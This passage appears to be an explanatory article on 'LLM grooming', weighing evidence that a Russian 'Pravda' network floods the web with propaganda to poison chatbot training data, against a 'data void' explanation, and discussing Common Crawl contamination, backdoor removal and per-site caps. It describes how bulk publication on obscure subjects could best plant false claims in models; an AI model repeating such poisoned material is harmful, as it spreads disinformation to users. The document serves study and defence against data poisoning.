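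The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the articles were meant for chatbots rather than people, and called the practice "LLM grooming". The group's researchers describe influencing chatbots only as the network's "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

In March 2025, the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, using obscure ones designed to get around safeguards, and counting some answers as repeating the claims even though they identified them as disinformation.

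The researchers ran their own test in April 2025, putting 13 questions to four chatbots several times from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda site to support a false claim. Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions that matched Pravda stories and had little coverage elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published very little, and that there was little evidence of grooming.

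Neither test can show what the models learned in training, because the chatbots could search the web. A chatbot that finds a Pravda article while answering a question can repeat it even if its training data contained no such article. The difference matters because a company can remove a site from search results at once but can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

The grooming and data-void explanations also overlap more than Alyukov and colleagues suggest. They expected successful grooming to produce Pravda citations across many kinds of question. But an attacker who publishes in bulk should do best on narrow subjects, where few honest pages contradict him, just as a spammer does best with a word that nobody else uses. Their finding is consistent with the network filling a data void either by chance or on purpose.

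DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides better evidence about training. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found articles from the Pravda network and the Russian broadcaster RT in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. It also reports that a major open-weights model, which anyone can download and run, could sometimes reproduce the propaganda DFRLab had audited nearly word for word. A model without web access can do that only if it has learned the text.

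This shows that propaganda can get into a model, but not that flooding the web put it there. Pravda sites copy other outlets, so a model may have learned the same words from the original. A model that recites an article when a researcher prompts it also won't necessarily give false answers to ordinary users. DFRLab says the only remedy for a poisoned model is a full and very expensive retraining. That seems too strong, because additional training on clean data considerably weakened some backdoors.

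No public investigation appears to have confirmed that deliberate mass publication harmed a deployed model through its training. The lack of a confirmed case counts against claims that such harm is already widespread. It is weaker evidence that the method doesn't work, because companies rarely publish their training data and nobody would notice a backdoor until someone used it. A convincing test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the mass-published articles and one without, and compare the answers they give when web search is switched off.

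A developer that wanted to limit the network would have to apply one cap to all 150 sites together. The network's 3.6 million articles average about 24,000 per site, so a cap of 1,000 articles per site would still admit 150,000. Even with a cap of 1,000 for the whole network, those articles could be most of a model's training data about an obscure claim, such as one about a secret laboratory in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues recommend supporting journalists and researchers who publish reliable information on neglected subjects, which would add evidence against the false claim to both search results and training sets.
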